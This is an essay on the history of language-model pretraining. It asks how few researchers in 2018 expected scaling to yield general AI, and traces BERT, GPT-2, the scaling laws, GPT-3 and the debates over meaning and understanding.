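The email is good evidence of what Lehman thought, because it is dated and he wasn't writing for the public. It is weaker evidence of opinion inside Google. The lawyers in the antitrust case wanted documents about search, so the collection probably wouldn't include an email predicting general AI, even if a Google employee wrote one in 2018.

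### Ilya Sutskever's two talks

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its research director, had more reason than most researchers to connect pretraining with general AI. He had worked on AlexNet, the 2017 sentiment network and GPT-1, and he said publicly that general AI might be near.

Four months before GPT-1, Sutskever discussed language models in *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a guest lecture for an MIT course on general AI. A copy of the course schedule in Tencent Cloud's *2018MIT课程* (2018) gives the date as February 1. When a questioner called the state of language generation "pretty abysmal", Sutskever agreed that language was far from solved. But he said that simply scaling up existing models would go "surprisingly far", and that a language model with a thousand layers would be pretty amazing (GPT-1 had 12). Nobody had the computing power for it yet, but he thought that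 would change very soon.

He added that something fundamental was still missing, and he did not say that scale alone would be enough. Researchers train a network, then freeze it and use it, although he thought the important part happened during training. He wanted models that kept learning while people used them.

This is as clear a forecast about larger language models as any on record from before GPT-1. It is only half of the general-capability reading, however, because Sutskever's ideas about general AI in the same lecture did not concern language models. Most of the lecture was about agents that learn by acting, especially through self-play, where copies of a program learn by competing with each other. OpenAI's bot for one-on-one Dota 2 had gone from random moves to beating the world champion in about five months. Self-play appealed to him because it turns computing power into data. The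 agents create new challenges for each other as they improve, so the training material never runs out.

He then speculated about a society of such agents, which would have to develop language, negotiation, trade and politics to deal with each other. He said that if fully general intelligence could emerge there, and if the Dota bot's rapid progress was typical, the agents' competence should rise very quickly. These agents would learn language from each other, whereas GPT-1 learned it from romance and fantasy novels. A listener would have left thinking that larger language models were a good idea and that general AI might come from games.

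By November he had GPT-1's results to talk about. On November 9, he gave a keynote at the AI Frontiers Conference in San Jose. Synced's *OpenAI Founder*, a report from the following week, quotes his conclusion that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". He and his colleagues had reviewed six years of progress, and he argued that deep learning had repeatedly and quickly broken through barriers that people thought insurmountable. Synced lists his evidence:

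- In image classification, the error on ImageNet fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016.
- In English-to-French translation, the standard BLEU score rose from 37 in 2014 to 45 in 2018.
- Neural networks could now generate convincing images.
- Programs had beaten professional players at Go and Dota 2.
- The computing power used to train networks had grown enormously, as OpenAI had reported in May.

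GPT-1 is not on this list or in the slides that the organisers posted. The slides also describe unsupervised learning, which includes pretraining on raw text, as an open challenge. This does not prove that Sutskever saw no connection between GPT-1 and general AI.

In his abstract in the programme for the AI Frontiers Conference (2018), however, Sutskever promised to present OpenAI's results on unsupervised learning in language, alongside OpenAI Five and a robot hand that had learned to handle objects in simulation. He may well have talked about GPT-1 without a slide, or dropped it for lack of time. He wrote that pretraining and fine-tuning could achieve "a significant improvement over state of the art". This presents the work as transfer learning, in words that any of the four teams might have used.

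Sutskever said in February that larger language models would go surprisingly far, and in November that general AI might be near. He may have connected the two claims, and as a co-author of GPT-1 he probably thought about it. But in November he was extrapolating from progress in deep learning as a whole, and pretraining would have been one more example of it. He called near-term general AI a serious possibility without guaranteeing it, and used the talk to urge researchers to prepare by working on the risks.

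### How rare the general-capability reading was

The statements described here come from 37 people: the 26 survey respondents, Metz's seven interviewees, Luong, Wang, Lehman and Sutskever. None of them said in these statements that scaling up pretraining would lead to general AI. A few said that larger models would be much better at language, and one said that general AI might be near. Bengio came closest to ruling out the general-capability interpretation.

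That is decent evidence that few academics who worked on language expressed the view publicly. They make up most of the survey, had no obvious reason to hide their expectations, and many volunteered that current models lacked understanding or common sense.

People watching for general AI seem to have paid attention to things other than language-model pretraining. *Thoughts on short timelines*, a late 2018 post on a website about risks from future technology, argues that progress was too slow for general AI within ten years. Its author saw no breakthrough since March 2016 comparable to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at Go, and gave as an example of ground-breaking progress a system that trained on one game and then played many others well. GPT-1 and BERT had recently shown transfer from one training task to about a dozen others, all of them in language. One post can't represent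 everyone who worried about AI, but agents in games or simulated worlds were also presented as the route to general abilities in Sutskever's lecture and the panel at the Indaba.

There is much less evidence of what researchers thought privately, especially at OpenAI. Sutskever is the only OpenAI employee among the 37, and the company's stated goal was general AI. He made his remark about the thousand-layer model when answering an audience question. If nobody had asked, there might be no dated record of his view, and others at OpenAI may never have been asked. When it announced GPT-1, the company had at least pointed to further gains from scale.

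OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a single machine, which is a hint that in early 2018 the company was not confident it had found the path to general AI. With that confidence, it would probably have used more machines. The small budget is weaker evidence of what OpenAI expected by the end of the year, because GPT-1 was the experiment that made the idea worth taking seriously.

Later recollections could fill some of this gap, but they should be treated with caution. People describing an old forecast already know how things turned out, and can easily remember a hunch as a firm prediction, or a claim about neural networks in general as a claim about language models. People whose forecasts failed also have much less reason to bring them up. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI in 2018, has since described a memo on scaling that he wrote in 2017. His account may be entirely accurate, and it makes it more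 likely that someone at OpenAI held the general-capability view before GPT-1, but it doesn't show how many colleagues shared that view or how confident they were.

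## How the interpretations fared after 2018

The transfer-learning interpretation was the safest forecast of 2018, and it proved correct within about a year. In October 2019, Google announced that its search engine was using BERT for about one in ten English-language queries in the United States. This fell short of the takeover Eric Lehman had predicted in his email ten months earlier, but he was right that BERT would spread beyond web answers.

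### Encoders still in use

BERT is an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors for uses such as sorting or searching. GPT-1 is a decoder, which produces text one token at a time. The famous systems since 2018 are mostly decoders, but developers have kept improving encoders. RoBERTa and ALBERT came out in 2019. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, including ULMFiT co-author Jeremy Howard, introduced ModernBERT in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024). They trained it on 2 trillion tokens, compared with 3.3 billion words for BERT. Its larger version has 395 million parameters, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), slightly more than BERT-large's 340 million.

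Fine-tuned encoders are attractive because they are small. *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) reports that one can classify text as well as a language model with 100 times as many parameters. A company that sorts millions of messages a day has little reason to pay for the larger model. *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) describes an encoder for searching medical records and extracting information from them. *LettuceDetect* (2025) uses ModernBERT to detect made-up statements in the answers of larger language models. The method is still pretraining followed by fine-tuning, as it was in 2018, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

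Download counts suggest that this kind of use is very common. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) covers the publishers behind 80% of the site's downloads. Text encoders made up more than 45% of those publishers' downloads, and text decoders 9.5%. RoBERTa accounted for 48% of Meta's downloads, and the much more famous Llama models for 9%. The pattern continued in 2026. theCUBE Research reports about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder released years earlier, and found that none of the year's 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026.

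Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that a download only retrieves a file, so download counts don't show how much computing each model does. An automated system can fetch the same file many times, and someone who uses a chatbot through its maker's website downloads nothing. Encoders probably account for a much smaller share of all AI use than of downloads. Still, Ruder and others were right to expect pretrained networks to become everyday components, which are still recognisably BERT eight years later.

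### GPT-2 at four sizes

None of this supports the general-capability interpretation, because each encoder still needs further training for its task. The first good test of that interpretation came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) combined pretraining on raw text with Salesforce's proposal to give a model its task in words, two ideas that had been separate in 2018.

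Their argument starts from what a general system has to do. A system for one task models the probability of an output given an input. A system for many tasks also needs to know which task it is doing:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{input},\text{task})$$

All three parts can be text, as in Salesforce's decathlon. If the training text contains translations from English into French, the total penalty for poor predictions includes the penalty for predicting the French words badly. A network that predicted everything as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible, but training may not get anywhere near that point. In preliminary tests, Radford and colleagues found that sufficiently large models could learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with ordinary labelled training.

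To train GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers needed text in which people demonstrate many tasks without meaning to, such as an article that quotes a French phrase and then explains it in English. They collected about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. The pages contained 40 gigabytes of text, eight times as much as GPT-1 was trained on. Unlike Trinh and Le, the researchers did not pick pages for their resemblance to the test questions.

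They trained four models of the same design but different sizes on this text. The smallest matches GPT-1 in size, and only the largest is called GPT-2. None was trained on the tests below.

| Parameters (millions) | Last word of a passage (LAMBADA), % right | Missing name in a children's book, % right | Perplexity on newspaper text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 46.0 | 83.4 | 65.9 |
| 345 | 55.5 | 87.1 | 47.3 |
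| 762 | 60.1 | 88.0 | 40.3 |
| 1,542 | 63.2 | 89.1 | 35.8 |

LAMBADA uses passages whose last word a person can guess only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. Accuracy rose with each increase in model size, although the first increase, which tripled the size, added 9.5 points and the last, which doubled it, added 3.1.

These tests are close to ordinary next-word prediction, so the other tasks are more informative about general ability. On the 273 Winograd schemas, GPT-2 scored 70.7%, compared with 63.7% for Trinh and Le's fourteen models combined. On CoQA, a set of conversations about text passages, it scored 55 out of 100, which matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. A system based on BERT, however, was close to the human score of 89. GPT-2 also reached a BLEU score of 11.5 translating French into English. This surprised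 Radford and colleagues, who had tried to remove all non-English pages and found only 10 megabytes of French left.

Some of GPT-2's results were poor. To get a summary, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:", which internet users put before a short version of a text, to the end of a news article. The summaries scored 21.4, while three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. Without the abbreviation GPT-2 scored 15.0, so the hint did affect its output. It answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, about five times as many as the smallest model. Radford and colleagues wrote that for practical purposes its zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able".

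GPT-2 was a weak general system, but its scores mostly rose with model size on tasks as different as translation and trivia, a trend the 2018 results had not shown.

At least one person publicly changed his mind because of GPT-2. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, commented on the model while people were still arguing about its release. He was surprised that the results took only about ten times more data and parameters. He wrote that this "lends a lot of support to the hypothesis" that unsupervised learning, with enough computing power and varied data, can lead to generally capable AI, which is almost exactly the general-capability reading. Shah also took GPT-2 as some evidence that a machine could pass for a person in conversation before it was generally capable, so he was not treating fluent text as proof of generality.

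### The scaling laws of January 2020

Four sizes make a short curve. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a great many Transformers at OpenAI, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The prediction penalty $L$ followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

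$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095},\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (excluding those for the vocabulary and word positions), $D$ is the number of tokens, and $C$ is the computing power, assuming a good split between model size and amount of text. The constants $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ come from fitting the curves. Doubling the parameters lowers the penalty by about 5%, and multiplying the computing power by ten lowers it by 11%.

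The returns are small, but better than the Baidu study implied. Halving the penalty takes about 1,500 times as much text on the new curve, compared with 39,000 times on Baidu's. The comparison is rough because Baidu used recurrent networks that predicted whole words. In June 2018, language models had room to grow to about 1,940 times GPT-1's computing power. The new exponent predicts that this growth would lower the penalty by 32%, compared with a quarter using Baidu's.

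Two later findings bear on the disputes of 2018. The shape of the network hardly mattered: a very wide Transformer with 6 layers had a penalty within 3% of that of one with 48 layers, so the gains did not depend on finding a clever design. Kaplan and colleagues also tested the models on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia. The penalty there was higher than on the training text by a roughly constant amount, but the two fell together, so the models were not just getting better at imitating the kind of pages that people share on Reddit.

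The scaling laws describe prediction loss, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether reducing it would improve performance on useful tasks. This doubt was also the best sceptical argument in 2018. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that smooth progress might hide sudden changes in ability, just as steady economic growth doesn't reveal which inventions produce it. They also calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute, give or take a factor of ten, and must break down by then. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats scaling laws as descriptions of the measured range only, because different experiments produce different slopes.

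### GPT-3

Four months later, OpenAI published GPT-3 and answered much of the open question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest, the one usually called GPT-3, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI had put GPT-1 at 0.96, so the increase in two years was:

$$\frac{3{,}640}{0.96}\approx 3{,}800\approx 2^{11.9}$$

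This used up the 11 doublings of headroom from 2018 and one more. GPT-3 took about twice as much computing as AlphaGo Zero.

The prediction penalty stayed close to the power law over the extra range. The researchers then tested the models by putting solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, into the input and letting the models continue the text. This method, called few-shot learning, doesn't change the models' parameters.

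| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| Conversation about a passage (CoQA) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Winograd schemas | 70.7 | – | 88.6 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4.1 | 14.6 | 29.9 |

GPT-2's input for the factual questions included example questions and answers, so the fairest comparison for that score is with the last column. The Winograd score is slightly inflated because 132 of the schemas were in GPT-3's training text. GPT-3 scored 86.2% on the schemas with no detected overlap.

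GPT-3 can be compared directly with the 2018 approach on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. BERT-large averaged 69.0, using a separate copy fine-tuned for each of the eight tasks on about 125,000 labelled examples in total. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 using one unchanged network, with 32 examples per task in its input. The best fine-tuned system was still far ahead at 89.0.

GPT-3's performance was also very uneven. On COPA, the test of cause and effect, it scored 92.0 to BERT-large's 70.6. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. It also did badly at natural language inference, the task at the centre of the artifact disputes. The researchers suspected that a model reading only from left to right is at a disadvantage when comparing two sentences. BERT's developers had said the same about GPT-1.

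GPT-3's most interesting results came from tasks that rarely occur in ordinary text. One was to restore a word with random punctuation or spaces between its letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 did this correctly 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many, so it was learning the task from the examples in its input. In arithmetic, it got all the two-digit additions right and 80% of the three-digit ones. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. When GPT-3 got an answer wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1, an error that recalling memorized answers would not produce.

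These abilities did not all grow smoothly with size. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit sums right only about half the time, and other kinds of arithmetic less than 10% of the time. On ANLI, a difficult inference test, every model smaller than the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored at chance. The full model reached 40% on the third and hardest part, where guessing gives 33%. Better prediction did bring new abilities, but no one could have worked out from the prediction curve alone which ones would appear or when. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came just from scaling up the model and its data.

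The GPT-3 paper also contains a little evidence about who had expected this. In its list of contributions, it credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with initially predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and calls Sutskever "an early advocate for scaling large generative likelihood models". The list dates from 2020, so it doesn't establish what any of them believed in 2018, but the description of Sutskever fits his remark in February 2018 about a language model with a thousand layers.

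### What later training added

Today's systems are not simply larger versions of GPT-3. Developers now continue after pretraining with several other kinds of training:

- In instruction tuning, they fine-tune the network on many tasks written as requests with good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing the text.
- To learn from human feedback, they have people compare answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and adjust the language model towards answers that score well.
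- In reinforcement learning on reasoning, the network writes out solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming, and training makes the successful kinds of solution more likely.

They also connect the model to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and feed the results back into its input.

It is tempting to ask what percentage of a modern system's ability comes from each stage, but the stages depend on each other too much for that. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct solution only if the network sometimes finds one. If its chance of success on one attempt is $p$, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is:

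$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose reinforcement learning allows 64 attempts at each problem. A network that succeeds once in 100 tries will solve 47% of the problems at least once and can learn from those solutions. One that succeeds once in 100,000 tries will solve only 0.06% and learn almost nothing. In this hypothetical example, nearly all the credit could go to either stage, because reinforcement learning would fail without the 1% success rate that pretraining provides, and pretraining alone would leave a system that is wrong 99% of the time.

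GPT-3 scored 14.4% on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, when given no examples, and 41.5% when given a few dozen, without any change to the network. Most of the knowledge behind the higher score must already have been in the network, since a few dozen examples cannot contain the answers to thousands of other questions. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, reports that just adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer got large models to solve reasoning problems with decent accuracy. Some of the ability that instruction tuning seems to add was therefore already there from pretraining, but users had trouble drawing it out. It is harder to say how much of the ability seen after reinforcement learning came from pretraining, because a system can practise for far longer and find methods that its training text rarely contains.

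Pretraining has improved in ways other than scale. Willison (2026) quotes figures from nanochat, a small training project, which put the original cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000. By January 2026, the project could spend about $73 to train a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. That 600-fold saving comes from better methods and cheaper computing. Comparing GPT-2 with a modern model only by the size of their training runs would leave out this improvement.

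### Whether pretraining was enough, and whether anyone could have known

Pretraining did lead to general systems. As of late 2026, the strongest language models, all built on pretrained networks, write software, use tools to carry out long series of steps, and prove new mathematical theorems. They may or may not meet OpenAI's definition of general AI. But as expected under the general-capability reading, abilities kept spreading across tasks as pretraining grew, well beyond what the 2018 benchmarks could measure.

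The record does not support the stronger claim that scaling up pretraining was enough on its own. The GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", warned that scaling pure prediction was "likely to hit limits", partly because the training treats every token as equally important and partly because useful assistants need to pursue goals. It proposed learning from people, reinforcement learning and adding images, and developers went on to do all three. In December 2024 Sutskever told a conference that "Pre-training as we know it will end". According to Keshwani's outline, the talk moved from the scaling hypothesis to problems with data, and then to agents and synthetic data. Sutskever's statement carries some weight because he was an early advocate of scaling, but it is a forecast about future progress and doesn't measure what pretraining had contributed by then.

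It would be unfair to fault researchers in 2018 for not knowing this. If someone that November had tested the largest language model in *Mesh-TensorFlow*, with 4.9 billion parameters, on arithmetic and hard inference questions, it would have failed nearly all of them, judging by GPT-3's smaller versions. A reasonable observer would have counted those failures against the general-capability reading.

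Researchers in 2018 could have learned more than they did. The links used to collect GPT-2's training text stop at December 2017, the Transformer was public, and many companies could have afforded the $43,000 training cost. Any well-funded laboratory could have produced GPT-2's results that year, with some extra spending on trial runs. Those results would have justified a change of view like Shah's, from thinking the idea had little support to thinking it had a good deal. They would not have shown that a model a hundred times larger could do three-digit sums, or that further training after pretraining would work as well as it has.

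### The word "understanding"

The understanding reading is harder to judge, because people disagreed about what would count as understanding. For someone like Manning, who thinks meaning comes in degrees, the evidence for it is now much stronger. GPT-3 could add numbers whose sum it had almost certainly never seen and learn an invented spelling game from a few examples. These abilities are better evidence of understanding than a high GLUE score, because GPT-3 had not learned shortcuts for the tasks from a labelled training set. But it could not tell whether a word meant the same thing in two sentences, which was equally good evidence of how much was missing in 2020.

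Even these results can be interpreted in different ways. The GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", says it is unclear whether the model learns a new task from the examples in its input or recognises one it met during training. It suggests that the answer probably varies by task, with word games closer to real learning and translation closer to recognition. The difference matters a lot to a critic who requires understanding to be flexible, but not to a user who wants a correct translation.

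Scores since 2018 haven't settled the matter for people who hold that meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it, because no text-only score could. Many newer models also train on images and act through tools, so their results no longer show what a model can learn from text alone. Bengio's claim in the 2018 survey, that training on text would not be enough without a model of how the world works, was easier to test. Pretrained systems now use language well enough to do skilled work. Either they can do this without a model of the world, and Bengio was wrong, or prediction and later training produced such a model without anyone designing it, and he was right that one was needed but wrong about how hard it would be to produce.

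## Why few researchers expected general capability

None of the 26 researchers in the 2018 Indaba survey wrote that scaling up pretraining would lead to general AI. Neither did the seven people who discussed BERT in The New York Times that November. There are seven plausible explanations, listed here in rough order of support, strongest first:

1. There was little evidence in 2018, and earlier pretraining fashions had faded.
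2. Many researchers thought that text alone could not teach a model about the world.
3. Fine-tuning hid what a pretrained network could do unaided.
4. Careers rewarded benchmark gains and new designs, and academics lacked computing power.
5. Dataset artifacts had taught people to distrust high scores.
6. People who thought about general AI expected it from reinforcement learning and agents.
7. The people who scaled up models seldom talked to academic language researchers.

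Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different behavior. Researchers who doubted general capability because there was little evidence for it should have changed their minds when more arrived, while those who doubted it on principle should have said so at the time and been less swayed by new results.

### Memories and dated records

Few statements survive from 2018, so this section relies heavily on three later sources. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from May and June 2022, after GPT-3 and before ChatGPT. Its 327 respondents had each co-written at least two recent papers in the field's main venues. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, the months in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. In 2025, Quanta Magazine published an oral history based on interviews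 with 19 current and former language researchers.

Everyone Quanta interviewed knew how the story had turned out, but two of them also left dated texts, so their memories can be checked. In 2020 Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, wrote *To Dissect an Octopus*, a response to Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which denied that language models could learn meaning. He told Quanta that his response was "eviscerating" if you read between the lines. But in the response he wrote that their argument "holds a lot of value for AI researchers" and warned against over-valuing work on scaling. He may have been politer in print than in private, but the interview alone makes him seem a firmer opponent of the paper than his response does.

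Sam Bowman's recollection fits his earlier writing better. He told Quanta that he used to check the entries to a benchmark leaderboard and noticed that more and more of them were old or simple ideas scaled up. It became clear to him that "pretty powerful general systems" were coming. In his 2021 paper on underclaiming, Bowman also expected larger-scale training to keep bringing improvements as computing got cheaper, but he was more cautious about the pace and expected the upheavals in medicine, law and education to take "many years or decades".

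### Little evidence and a history of fading fashions

By the end of 2018, nobody had compared pretrained networks of several sizes on tasks they had not been trained for. GPT-1's zero-shot curves showed the performance of only one network during training. It was reasonable for researchers to wait for more evidence before expecting general capability.

Researchers had also seen promising methods come to little, such as the layer-by-layer pretraining that Kyunghyun Cho had worked on. In his answers to Kamper and colleagues, Cho also recalled "impossibly many papers" from 2014 and 2015 that applied word2vec to anything people could find, most of which the field had already forgotten. ELMo and BERT could easily have come to little too. R. Thomas McCoy, who later led the work on the HANS test, told Quanta that in the summer of 2017 his research team considered looking into Transformers and decided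 that they were "clearly just a flash in the pan".

Bender and Koller made the same point about the whole history of the field. Grammar-based methods gave way to statistical ones, which gave way to neural networks. Each generation of researchers felt they were making constant progress, until serious shortcomings appeared that their methods could not fix.

GPT-3 changed minds in 2020, according to accounts in Quanta, as one would expect if lack of evidence had been the main obstacle. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access and tried it on the problems from his recent doctoral students' dissertations. Work that had taken a student five years seemed reproducible in a month, and he calls the experience a "career-existential crisis". Christopher Potts of Stanford set out to show his group that GPT-3 had merely memorised things. He gave it logic questions that he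 expected it to fail, tried again, and then had to admit that it was "much more than a party trick". Yejin Choi, who studies common sense, remembers GPT-2's common-sense knowledge as close to worthless and GPT-3's as about two-thirds good.

Besides these recollections, there is a dated account. Irpan (2020), a robot-learning researcher, wrote in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* that GPT-3's results were better than he had expected. He had already brought forward his forecasts for general AI before people began trying GPT-3, partly because learning without labels had improved much faster than he had predicted.

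The survey is the best evidence against this explanation, because it was conducted two years after GPT-3, when the shortage of evidence was much less severe. Michael and colleagues asked whether scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in language processing. Only 17% agreed. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar, would be necessary for some important problems.

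But the statement is so extreme that even someone who expected language models to become very capable with the help of new training methods would have had to reject it. Fifty-seven percent agreed with a milder statement, that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards general AI. Nobody surveyed the field on that question in 2018, so the size of the change is unknown, but majority agreement would have been very surprising then.

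### The argument that text is not enough

Researchers who gave a reason for their doubts in 2018 often said that text leaves out too much. Bengio and Augenstein said this in the Indaba survey, and the first open problem Felix Hill named in the answers collected by Kamper and colleagues was how to connect language with the world we perceive. That summer, Ruder's newsletter issue *Learning Meaning in NLP, Recurrence in NNs, Q&A with Yoshua Bengio* described a Twitter discussion about whether a model trained only on raw text could learn what a sentence means. Ruder thought language modelling gave some signal about meaning, but that models would need more explicit inductive biases, which are assumptions built into a network that steer what it learns.

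Bender and Koller's paper grew out of the same discussion. It came too late to have influenced anyone in 2018, but it is the fullest version of an argument that people were already making. It has four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language. Bender and Koller write it as $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent, the thing a speaker uses it to get across. To understand an expression is to recover $i$ from $e$.
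2. The text that a language model trains on contains only the expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to work out which intents they go with.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

This argument alone does not establish what a language model can do. Bender and Koller add that useful replies depend on the physical and social world, so a system without access to that world would fail a sensitive enough test.

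Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place, which works for small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say such things. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. When they gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

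A second example is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but not on the results of running any of it. Bender and Koller say it would be absurd to expect the model to work out what a program outputs, because nothing in the code shows how to execute it.

Julian Michael disputed the third step, and his reply is strongest on the Java example. Programmers write automatic checks into their code, such as `assertEquals(square(3), 9)`, which tests that the function `square` returns 9 when given 3. A model that has reached the comma has to predict the 9, and one way to do that is to work out what the function does. Bender and Koller had acknowledged such checks, but thought that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret them. Michael answered that the model needs no special equipment, because the checks come up as ordinary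 next-token problems.

Michael also proposed a variation on the octopus thought experiment. In it, the octopus has learned from text alone how all the colour words are ordered from light to dark, from warm to cool, and from strong to washed out. It swims ashore, and A shows it what "light", "warm" and a few other words refer to. It can then use "lavender" correctly without anyone pointing to something lavender. Michael found it hard to say that the octopus learned the word only on the beach. If so little contact with the world makes this possible, most of the learning of meaning may happen through text.

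His third objection was that GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages, not to give good advice, so a bad answer about bears did not show that it lacked the knowledge. Bender and Koller had also argued that simple arithmetic was beyond any pure language model, but the blogger Gwern Branwen soon found that GPT-3 answered their arithmetic questions correctly. With extra prompting, it also gave passable advice about the bear. Michael thought the need for extra prompting partly proved Bender and Koller's point, since a helpful person would not need it.

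Their conclusion is narrower than it sounds because it exempts models trained on labelled tasks, where a label like "entailment" gives the model some information about how two texts relate. The exemption includes BERT as nearly everyone used it. They also considered translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages, with no matched sentences. If these became as good as ordinary systems, they wrote, it would seem either to contradict their conclusion or to show that accurate translation does not require understanding. The second possibility makes the argument hard to use as a forecast, because success at almost any text task could likewise be taken to show that the task does not require understanding.

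As an explanation for what people expected, the argument has good support from 2018. The survey suggests that it cannot be the whole story, though. Among respondents who took a side, 51% agreed with Michael and colleagues that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Even if everyone who believed in scaling was among them, then

$$\frac{51-17}{51}\approx 67\%$$

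of the people who thought text could be enough still rejected the claim about scaling. (The figure is approximate, because different people declined to answer each question.) The two beliefs do go together somewhat, with a correlation of 0.30, and belief that text-only models can understand had a correlation of 0.42 with seeing recent progress as a step towards general AI. Julian Michael himself is an example of someone who found the octopus argument weak as a prediction and did not conclude that larger models would become generally capable.

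### Fine-tuning and untested abilities

In 2018 researchers normally fine-tuned BERT before they tested it, so they did not see whether it could do a task it had never trained on. If this is why few of them expected general capability, they should have been more impressed when they could type a request into a model than when BERT broke records.

In interviews with Quanta, Julian Michael called BERT a phase transition for the field and GPT-3 "something more visceral". Nazneen Rajani recalled that GPT-3 generated the claim that women should not be allowed to vote, but that she could still teach it a completely new task in three or four lines of ordinary language. Tal Linzen of New York University said five or ten years earlier he would never have thought that typing an instruction into a language model would get it to do what he asked.

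GPT-3 differed from BERT in size as well as in how people used it. It had about 500 times as many parameters as BERT-large, so it is unclear from the reactions how much of the surprise came from being able to use the model by typing to it.

Fine-tuning may have mattered more for how much work people thought progress would take. If every new ability takes a new labelled dataset, a general system needs an enormous number of them. In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues wrote that it would be very difficult to keep creating datasets on the scale this might require, which is one reason they looked for another approach. Irpan, starting from the same premise, had been gloomier and expected labelling to become the bottleneck for machine learning as a whole. By his reading of two scaling studies, a network ten times larger needs between 4 and 50 times as much data. Three such steps would take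 between 64 and 125,000 times as much, and if people had to label all of it, networks could not keep growing for long.

Irpan also quotes a tweet from March 2017 in which Richard Socher, who later worked on the natural language decathlon, advised people to label data for a week instead of spending a month on an unsupervised method. This was good advice for anyone building a product, but people who followed it were less likely to find out what an unsupervised method could do.

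The trouble with this explanation is that there was little impressive ability to hide in 2018. The usual practice hid a possible trend across model sizes more than it hid such ability. Without fine-tuning, GPT-1 did worse than crude word matching at answering questions, and OpenAI had published its zero-shot tests. A researcher who typed questions into GPT-1 would have been unimpressed. Direct use could also make a model seem less capable than it was. *To Dissect an Octopus* describes an experiment by Allyson Ettinger in which BERT filled the blank in "A robin is not a ___" with "robin" and "bird". This looks like a failure to understand "not", but Michael thought it might instead reflect that BERT learned to predict what people write, which is different from what is true.

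### Careers, status and computing power

In 2018 Kamper and colleagues asked what advice a new graduate student should get. Anders Søgaard suggested mixing easy projects with questions about the current paradigm, because "you don't win best paper awards adding layers to LSTMs". In other answers, Sebastian Riedel complained about leaderboard chasing and "architecture hacking", and Augenstein complained about an obsession with beating the state of the art by trying out network designs.

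Adding layers is, roughly, what scaling is. If Søgaard was right about the awards, an ambitious student had a reason to avoid it.

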